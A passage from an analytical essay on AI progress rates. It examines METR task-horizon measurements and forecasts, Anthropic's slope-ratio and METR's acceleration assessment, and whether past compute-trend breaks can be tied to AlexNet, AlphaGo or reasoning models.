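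In METR's series, GPT-4 already passed almost all the SWAA tasks in March 2023, so the fast growth of late 2024 and 2025 happened among the longer tasks. The join between the SWAA tasks and the longer ones could distort the growth rate up to GPT-4, and so the size of the speed-up, but it can't explain why horizons barely rose for about a year after GPT-4 and then climbed quickly.

The conversion into human time doesn't seem to create the bend either, since the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated without that conversion closely track METR's horizons. But their method uses the same tasks and the same S-shaped function, so it can't show that equal steps in ability are equal amounts of progress.

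Some claims don't need a universal unit. Task length is enough to test whether the length of task that models can handle on METR's suite doubled faster after 2024, and to forecast when it will reach one month. Lewis's objection applies to the further claim that AI capability in general sped up by the same amount.

Data on developers behind the frontier could help separate the two explanations. If the scale is stretched above a certain score, each developer's progress should appear to speed up when its models reach that score, whether in 2024 or 2026. If new training methods caused a real speed-up, each developer's progress should speed up around when it adopts them, whatever its models' scores.

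## Checking which trend later models followed

By March 2025, METR had found that task horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months among models from 2024. Forecasts based on these rates differ widely after a year or two, so the horizons of later models can show which forecast was closer.

### Two forecasts from the same starting point

The leading model in March 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon on TH1.1 is 60 minutes (95% interval 32 to 106). The table below compares both forecasts, starting from that point, with what METR and others later reported.

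| Model | Released | Measured horizon (95% interval) | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74 to 201) | 71 minutes | 80 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | 102 minutes | 152 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | 146 minutes | 283 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | 2.6 hours | 5.2 hours |
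| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | probably over 16 hours | 3.8 hours | 10 hours |
| Best public model on TH2 | by 20 November 2026 | 27 hours | 7.9 hours | 37 hours |

The GPT-5.2 figure follows from the report in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long. The Mythos Preview entry is an inference, based on METR adding the model to its chart on 8 May 2026 and adding a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

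The seven-month forecast was too low every time. By February 2026 it was too low by a factor of almost four, and the four-month forecast by a factor of 1.7. For all four models with an interval in the table, the seven-month forecast falls below the interval and the four-month forecast falls inside it.

All the forecasts start from the same measurement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, so the four results favoring the faster trend aren't independent. If that model's true horizon were 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the seven-month forecasts would fall inside all four later models' intervals too. METR would then have to have badly underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet without underestimating the later models, which is possible but not very likely, since it ran them on the same tasks.

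When the forecasts start from o3, the slower trend predicts a horizon of 249 minutes for Opus 4.5 and the faster trend predicts 427. The measured horizon of 320 minutes is slightly nearer to the slower trend's forecast. The faster trend does so well in the table partly because o3, released less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had twice its horizon. A one-off jump in April 2025 followed by growth at a pace between the two trends would fit the 2025 results about as well as a steady four-month doubling.

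### How one model changed the verdict in November 2025

METR was still using its original suite, TH1, in 2025. On that suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes. The growth rate since o3 depended heavily on which later model an analyst compared with o3.

| Later model | Released | Horizon on TH1 (95% interval) | Doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 6.7 months |
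| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 minutes (81 to 411) | 8.1 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 4.5 months |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set a record but fell slightly below the seven-month trend. Opus 4.5, released five days later, was close to the four-month trend. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its chart on the day of its release but didn't add Opus 4.5 until 19 December. For that month, readers of the chart had good reason to think the fast growth of 2024 had ended.

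The measurements never supported such a sharp reversal. Each model's interval contains the other's central estimate, so the two might have been equally capable. The slowdown also mostly disappears on TH1.1, where METR's estimate for GPT-5 is much higher and the doubling time is 4.5 months from o3 to GPT-5 and 5.2 months from o3 to Opus 4.5.

An analyst can avoid some of this by deciding in advance which models will count and how long to wait for their measurements.

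### The measurement ceiling

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. The hardest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours.

Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It never solved the other five, and its estimated horizon depended heavily on those few results.

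Scores on ordinary benchmarks bunch together as models approach the maximum. Lee explains that scores on MMLU, an older test, bunched at around 88 to 93%, partly because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. A time horizon, by contrast, has no maximum, because the fitted curve can cross 50% at a length beyond the longest task. The estimate keeps rising, but its upper limit becomes almost meaningless.

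Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours appears to be the estimate before METR's March correction, which lowered it to about 12.) Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a horizon of 8 hours would imply a doubling time of about four months, in line with the existing fast trend, while a horizon of 20 hours would imply about five and a half weeks, far faster than that trend.

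The ceiling also left gaps in the series. In May 2026, METR's list of recent models without horizon estimates included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Nguyen and Fithian describe the TH1.1 chart as ending with Mythos that month.

Measuring longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to attempt one. Nguyen and Fithian report that even in TH1.1, METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

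Cotra raises the deeper problem that people can usually divide up very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split between several people, but a month-long software project can often be broken into pieces. If a "year-long" project is a collection of two-week tasks, an agent that handles two-week tasks reliably might be able to complete projects of almost any length. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead. The two measures have been very similar on METR's tasks so far, which range from about a second to 20 hours, but could diverge quickly on longer tasks.

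### METR's November 2026 update

According to Newsroom America, METR's new suite, TH2, adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. On the tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

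Some news coverage overstated the longest horizons. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. A 27-hour horizon is about two-thirds of a 40-hour week, and the fitted curve predicts success only half the time on tasks of that length.

The new doubling time of about 110 days doesn't by itself show that growth slowed during 2026, because the comparison with earlier estimates depends on the period each one covers. The new figure is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024, but shorter than the 131 days it estimated that month, on TH1.1, for models since 2023.

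How quickly horizons must have grown to reach 27 hours from earlier measurements gives a rough check on which trend later models followed. The model with the 27-hour horizon may have come out well before METR published the result on 20 November, so the table uses two possible dates.

| Starting point | Doublings to 27 hours | Doubling time if reached on 1 September | Doubling time if reached on 20 November |
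|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 4.8 | 117 days | 133 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | 2.3 | 120 days | 154 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 1.2 | 178 days | 246 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5.2 hours | 2.4 | 87 days | 120 days |

The first row is the most informative because it covers the longest period. It gives a doubling time of roughly four months, close to METR's estimate and well below seven months. The last two rows use the same model with different estimates of its horizon. Five hours and nine minutes is the lowest combined estimate in METR's March research note. Depending on which estimate is right and when a model reached 27 hours, the doubling time since February 2026 could be anywhere from 87 days (about the same as METR's January estimate) to 246 days (slower than the old seven-month trend).

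Each of these rows starts on TH1.1 and ends on TH2, so none is a clean measurement. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, some horizons changed by more than 50%, and the move to TH2 could have had effects of a similar size.

The 89-day doubling time estimated in January probably overpredicted later growth. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a time horizon of 48 hours by 1 September and 89 hours by 20 November. The measured horizon was 27 hours, lower by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. The change of task suite might explain the smaller gap, but its effect would have to be unusually large to explain all of the larger one.

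The human times in TH2 are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, and errors that grow with task length would distort the growth rate. If METR's estimates were accurate for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 27-hour tasks, the real growth since early 2025 would be one doubling smaller, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 4.6. The estimates for 27-hour tasks would have to be five times the true time to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

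ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's earlier data found that uncertainty in the human times barely changed the doubling time. But it couldn't test for a bias that grows with task length, which could matter more in TH2 because its tasks are longer and it relies more on estimates.

### Forecasts that later results overtook

A single noisy result can greatly change a careful forecaster's estimate. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the task horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. After METR measured Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

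By November, the January forecast looked much better than the March one. If the 27-hour horizon grew from 20 November at METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still within Cotra's original range. Reaching 100 hours would take almost two doublings in six weeks. A direct comparison is a little unfair, because Cotra was forecasting horizons on tasks like those in the older suite and doubted that METR could measure horizons that long. Even so, Opus 4.6 turned out to be a poor reason to quadruple the forecast.

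*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, also overshot. In a discussion of GPT-5 started by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a reader pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August. Opus 4.5 raised the 50% horizon to 320 minutes that November, but its 80% horizon would be about 80 minutes even if it were only four times shorter.

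Forecasts based on the slow trend could still turn out about right if they started from a high point. In April 2026, Lee started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, assumed a doubling time of six or seven months, and expected models to complete 40-hour tasks some time in 2027. At METR's faster pace, going from 27 hours to 40 takes about two months, which points to January 2027. Lee's forecast still looks reasonable, even though METR now estimates much faster growth than Lee assumed, because the 12-hour starting point already included much of the fast growth.

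### Horizons on real internal work

All these horizons come from tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Records of what AI companies' employees ask agents to do suggest much shorter horizons on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below 80%. The results were about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, according to Faisal. Both are shorter than GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's tasks more than a year earlier.

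Naam compared these figures with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the same models' ECI scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The companies' own publications provide evidence of a gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examined how much coding agents speed up research and where their performance remains uneven. According to Newsroom America's summary, it reported that models do worse on tasks employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report from October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

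The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on Naam's conversion from ECI scores. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI. This appears to be an 80% horizon, whereas METR's similar figure of 27 hours is a 50% horizon. If the usual ratio between the two still holds, METR's result corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, which would reduce the gap from 133 times to roughly 20 to 35 times. Real work still looks much harder for agents than METR's tasks, but a large part of the 133-fold gap comes from the extrapolation.

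Agents may also fail at real work for reasons unrelated to its length, such as missing information or an impossible request. Such failures can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If an agent's success curve gave it a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and 15% of tasks at every length then became impossible, its 80% horizon would fall to less than 4 minutes. Naam's addendum discusses impossible tasks as one of three objections to the analysis.

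A constant gap would affect only how long the horizons are, not how fast they grow. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, they would double just as often but lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. That delay matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will automate research, but it doesn't affect whether growth sped up in 2024.

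Naam also claims that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled. If that happened over four months while the real-work horizon was still growing, the forecast must have more than tripled, which means doubling in less than two and a half months. METR's measured pace would give growth of only 2.2x over the same period. At least some of the widening therefore came from a forecast that rose too fast.

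Four months is also too short to separate the rival trends, since a seven-month doubling time would give growth of 1.5x. The work was changing too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, reported that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If employees give better agents harder work, the measured horizon can stall even as the agents improve. The same post announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That doesn't contradict an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because a system can complete some very long tasks while failing more than a fifth of short ones.

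Other tests of real work also reveal more about how capable models are than about how fast they are improving. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes an Epoch AI trial of six models on the organization's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The trial covers only one date, so it can't show the models' rate of improvement.

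METR's judgement tasks offer weak evidence of improvement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. But they rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models' designs a year earlier. Those two ratings cannot be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure is therefore good evidence of fast growth on checkable tasks, but the growth rate on other research work is still unknown.

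## Judging claims of a further speed-up in 2026

The newest claim is that AI progress sped up again in late 2025 or 2026, after the speed-up dated to 2024. Nearly all the evidence concerns one company, Anthropic, and much of it comes from an index that outsiders can't recalculate. Public time horizons give the claim little support, because they kept growing at about their post-2024 pace.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

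The claim took shape in April 2026 with the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, called the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. To look for an acceleration, the company keeps only the Claude models that advanced its own frontier, splits the series at a chosen earlier model and fits a line to each part. Then it divides the slopes:

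slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

A ratio of 1 means the pace didn't change. Anthropic split the data at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the split at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the split at Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The earlier slope is almost the same either way, so the disagreement comes from the later line, which is based on very few models. Anthropic's next system card, for Opus 4.7, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months of progress at the old pace. The table below shows the approximate ratio from drawing a straight line from the old trend at each split to Mythos Preview, and how that ratio changes if the model's score is lower.

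| Mythos Preview's height above the old trend | Ratio, split at Opus 4.5 | Ratio, split at Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 points, as reported | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 2.8 points | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 point | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The same surplus gives a steeper line when spread over two months instead of four. A score three points lower would remove about half of the apparent speed-up, and an error of that size is plausible. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It also said it didn't know whether later models would continue the trend.

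Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend. It had no effect on the slope ratio, because it didn't beat Mythos Preview and so didn't count as a frontier model. That rule makes sense for tracking the best model, but it means that ordinary releases can't lower the ratio.

Outside evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was unusual in at least one field. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found the model around seven months ahead of trend. Most of those benchmarks test how well AI can build attacks on software, so the result is weak evidence about other skills.

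### Todd's review and the releases that followed

In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared several kinds of evidence and concluded that it was too early to tell.

| Measure | Sign of a speed-up | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two | only one model |
| Public ECI | none, by outside estimates | Epoch AI had not yet scored the model |
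| Time horizon | Opus 4.6 slightly above trend at 50% | on trend or slightly below at 80% |
| Revenue of frontier companies, without Google's Gemini | 3.2x growth in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, 8x annualised in early 2026 | Anthropic's growing share of the total |
| Researchers' productivity | Anthropic staff reported 4x | other estimates were about 1.6x |
| Price of renting AI chips | up 30% in four months, after falling about 30% a year | possibly a blip |

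The revenue figures show how a total can accelerate even when none of its parts do. Todd puts OpenAI's usual growth at 3 to 4x a year and Anthropic's at 10x. If OpenAI starts with 80% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5x a year, the total grows 4.8x in the first year, 6.2x in the second and 7.9x in the third, though each company's own growth is steady. (Anthropic's revenue did also speed up in early 2026, to an annualised 81x, which Todd thought it couldn't sustain.)

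Todd found two explanations for the benchmark results most plausible. One is that Mythos Preview may be a fluke, or a sign of Anthropic catching up after lagging on the ECI. The other is that Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future progress forward without changing the pace afterwards. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times larger.

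Todd said the next one or two big releases would be an important test. They scored close to trend on the public ECI. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, set a record in June, but it is only about half a point above the line through Epoch AI's record-setting reasoning models. Todd's guess that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of around 40 hours also looks high, since the best public model METR had measured by November reached 27 hours on METR's newer suite.

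The trend for Anthropic's own models is somewhat different. A line through the seven Claude models that set company records on the public index between February 2024 and September 2025 rises 13.2 points a year. The next table compares later models with that line and with one that rises twice as fast from 1 October 2025.

| Model | Released | Public ECI (90% interval) | Points above the earlier line | Expected if the pace had doubled |
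|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 (148.0 to 152.7) | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6) | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 (154.1 to 157.7) | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8) | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) | 3.5 | 10.7 |

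All six models scored above the old trend line and below the line for a doubled pace. Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released in April and May, look like a continuation of the old trend, while Fable 5 looks like a jump. But Anthropic already had Mythos Preview when it released the two Opus models, so they understate what it could build. Fable 5 is the fairest test, and its interval just reaches the score that a doubled pace would have produced. The public scores up to July therefore suggest that the pace has not doubled, but they don't rule it out.

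### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had later and better data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

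That range is a judgement based on all the evidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the AECI alone gave 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Since these estimates extend well below the 95% interval, the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise in the scores. METR also warned that the estimate could be too high if Anthropic had tuned its models to the benchmarks, or if its progress before October 2025 had been unusually slow.

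When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading.

The industry-wide figure also depends heavily on where the series is split. On the public ECI, the frontier rose 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and 18.2 points a year from there to Fable 5, which is 1.4 times as fast. Splitting the series instead at GPT-5, which came out two months earlier and scored 0.3 points lower, gives rates of 14.8 and 14.9, so the speed-up disappears.

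The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at about twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the factor was not yet 2. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report was less certain, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed its early-warning threshold. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

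### A jump, a new slope or both

A jump alone would also raise the slope ratio. Suppose Anthropic's pace stayed at 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview added a lasting 5.8 points halfway through the year starting in October 2025. A line fitted to evenly spaced models over that year would rise about 22 points, for a ratio of 1.6. If the line had to start from the old trend, the ratio would be about 1.5. So one larger model family could account for more than half of the amount by which METR's ratio of 1.9 exceeds 1.

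METR's reply relies on the unreleased models. If there had been only a one-time jump, later models should follow a line parallel to the old trend but above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change. But the unreleased models improve too quickly to fit that pattern. Including recent internal models raised the estimated ratio to about 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier system card.

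That reply rules out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that this combination fits quite well. The slope after Mythos Preview is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks later to give Anthropic's researchers time to benefit from the model.

Recent progress is almost as fast in dprkay's re-plot as in METR's analysis. The Mythos-class models rise 27 to 29 points a year in dprkay's versions, and METR's recent trend is about 29. dprkay's ratio of recent to earlier progress is lower mainly because it uses a different earlier period. METR's baseline ends in October 2025, while dprkay's runs up to Mythos Preview and includes Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were already improving faster. A ratio of 1.63 implies an earlier slope of about 17 points a year, whereas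 METR's ratio implies about 15.

Two other details make the re-plots harder to interpret. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones. If so, they add less evidence than separate models would. Without the Mythos class, the remaining, smaller models rise 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. That can't last long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from the larger models' output.

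METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This seems to count against the idea that one unusually large training run caused a jump, which was one of the explanations Todd favoured. dprkay first read the statement that way, but then wondered whether it applied only to the change in slope. If Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's compute trend, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 might have been well below it, and a jump between model classes would still be possible.

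nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread begun in 2024, accepts that Anthropic's slope changed in late 2025 but doubts that this was a further speed-up for AI as a whole. On the public ECI, the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show none at that time. Each company then had a single speed-up of about 2x, a year or so apart, and the frontier never reached four times its original pace. This would explain why METR's ratio is smaller when it includes every developer. The public scores up to July suggest less than a doubling for Anthropic, though, so the two speed-ups may not be as alike as this account needs.

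### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can refit the public ECI but not Anthropic's AECI. They don't know which internal benchmarks the AECI includes, how closely Anthropic's training resembles them, or how the result changes when some are left out. Anthropic says it ran such checks and the slope ratio was fairly stable. The link between its internal scores and the public ones also rests on only a few shared models and benchmarks.

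The dates are another source of doubt. Brinsa explains that METR dated one model, which was never released, by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. If the chart dates older models by their public release, the newest ones appear too early relative to them. A two-month difference would make a year's progress appear to take ten months, so the recent pace would look 20% faster. Dating every model by internal access would avoid this, but outsiders would need those dates to check the result.

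Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the dispute.

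The redacted material may make METR's case stronger than the published chart suggests, as Mowshowitz believes. METR also had no obvious reason to overstate the result, since it took no payment from Anthropic. But the redactions leave readers with little more than the chart if they want to judge the claim without relying on METR.

### How many more releases it would take

If Mythos Preview was only a jump and Anthropic's pace is still 15 points a year, the next models should continue at 15 from the higher level. If it has risen 1.9-fold, they should continue at about 29. The error in a slope fitted to evenly spaced models is roughly:

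error = s / (d × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

Here n is the number of models, d is the time between them in years, and s is the typical error in one score. Epoch AI's intervals for the strongest recent Claude models imply an s of about 2 points. With a new frontier model every two months, the errors are:

| Models, counting Mythos Preview | Months covered | Error in the slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
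| 3 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 14 | 1.9 |

Two slopes should differ by at least twice the error to be told apart with reasonable confidence. Distinguishing an unchanged pace from a 1.9-fold speed-up, a difference of about 14 points a year, takes four models, or three after Mythos Preview. Distinguishing an unchanged pace from a 1.63-fold speed-up takes four after Mythos Preview. Distinguishing a 1.63-fold speed-up from a 1.9-fold one takes seven, or more than a year of releases. If the typical error is 3 points instead of 2, each count goes up by one or two.

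These are minimums, because they assume independent errors and models of the same class. Early and late versions of one model shouldn't count twice, and a smaller model catching up with a larger one would make the slope look too steep. By July 2026, the only Mythos-class model in the public ECI was Fable 5, though Opus 5 nearly matched it. Anthropic's internal series may already have enough models to rule out a jump as the only explanation, as METR argues. Outsiders will need several more public releases to test that.

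## Linking a break to AlexNet, AlphaGo or reasoning models

The cause of a break matters for forecasting. If AI progress sped up in 2024 because developers were rapidly scaling up a cheap new training method, it should slow once the method becomes expensive. If it sped up because AI had begun to help with research, it could keep speeding up. Company rules can also depend on the cause. Cotra explains that under Anthropic's policy, a doubled pace of progress counts as dramatic acceleration only if it plausibly came from AI automating research rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

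A famous event near a break date is weak evidence of a cause, because AI has several landmark releases a year and break dates are often uncertain by a year or more. Three tests make the step from date to cause harder to get wrong:

- Does the break date, with its uncertainty, match the event?
- Does the proposed mechanism predict the size and duration of the change?
- Does the change appear where the mechanism works, and not elsewhere?

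A one-time switch to a better chip or training method makes a trend jump to a higher level. For the trend to stay steeper for years, something has to keep growing faster than before, such as budgets or the number of chips in each training run.

### AlexNet and graphics cards

AlexNet won its competition in September 2012, but compute growth may have sped up around 2010, and the systems of 2010 and 2011 were already well above the old trend. By 2009, researchers had already used graphics cards to train a network with 100 million parameters, one of several that Epoch AI lists as at least as large as AlexNet. Epoch AI thinks that training large models on graphics cards was common by 2010, while OpenAI describes graphics cards as uncommon in machine learning before 2012.

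If OpenAI is right, AlexNet could have mattered by popularizing graphics cards. But switching to them would have raised training compute only once. OpenAI's hardware figures for AlexNet and Xception, an image-recognition network from October 2016, help explain why compute kept growing.

| | AlexNet | Xception | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 2 | 60 | 30x | 4.9 |
| Peak speed per card (trillion operations a second) | 1.58 | 8.5 | 5.4x | 2.4 |
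| Training time | 5.5 days | 30 days | 5.5x | 2.4 |
| Training compute | | | 880x | 9.8 |

Faster cards account for only a quarter of the doublings. On their own, they would have doubled compute about every 20 months, roughly the pace before 2010. The rest came from using more cards and training for longer. This comparison covers just two systems, but OpenAI also attributed the growth across its whole series mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. AlexNet's win may well have encouraged that spending, though neither analysis measured its influence.

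Fast growth also wasn't confined to image recognition. For 2009 to 2022, Epoch AI found these doubling times:

| Field | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months (5.1 to 7.4) |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months (4.1 to 6.2) |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months (shrinking compute to 35.5) |
| Other, including speech and robotics | 19 | 6.8 months (5.8 to 8.2) |

Such broad growth seems more likely to have come from a broad change, such as the spread of deep learning and parallel computing, than from a single image-recognition system. The evidence is incomplete because Epoch AI has no separate trends for these fields before 2009, and they could have been growing at different rates until then.

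### AlphaGo and larger budgets

The proposed large-scale era starts almost exactly with AlphaGo because Epoch AI picked out the large-scale models by eye and AlphaGo was the earliest one it chose. The timing is therefore not evidence that AlphaGo caused a break. In fits that didn't sort models by size, the clearest change at the frontier was a slowdown in 2018.

AlphaGo may have been an early example of the change rather than its cause, if companies were already becoming willing to pay for much larger projects. Epoch AI favours that explanation, but says it would need inside knowledge to tell whether AlphaGo was a unique project or part of a continuing trend. A rise in funding would explain a jump in compute, but it doesn't by itself explain why compute for the large-scale group then grew more slowly than for other models.

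OpenAI's more technical explanation is that new methods let developers split a training run among many more chips. From 2014 to 2016, it says, adding chips brought diminishing returns, so runs rarely used more than about 100. One of the new methods was architecture search, in which a program designs and tests many small networks. A Google project trained 12,800 of them this way, using 800 graphics cards for 28 days. AlphaGo Zero could spread its work similarly because it learned from huge numbers of separate games.

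If this explanation is right, the largest runs should appear first in work that divides easily, and several did. But Google's translation system, whose research version used only 96 cards, used more compute than the architecture search, so parallel methods can't be the whole explanation. AlphaGo also didn't set off a consistent trend among game-playing systems. Compute for the 13 such systems in Epoch AI's sample is so scattered that Epoch couldn't tell whether it was growing.

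### Reasoning models and the 2024 break

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives a common explanation for the 2024 speed-up, that o1 and other reasoning models cut the doubling time of task horizons from about seven months to 3.5. It adds that Epoch AI's broader data point in a similar direction. But Epoch AI dated the ECI break to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September. Even the 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August, 24 days before the release.

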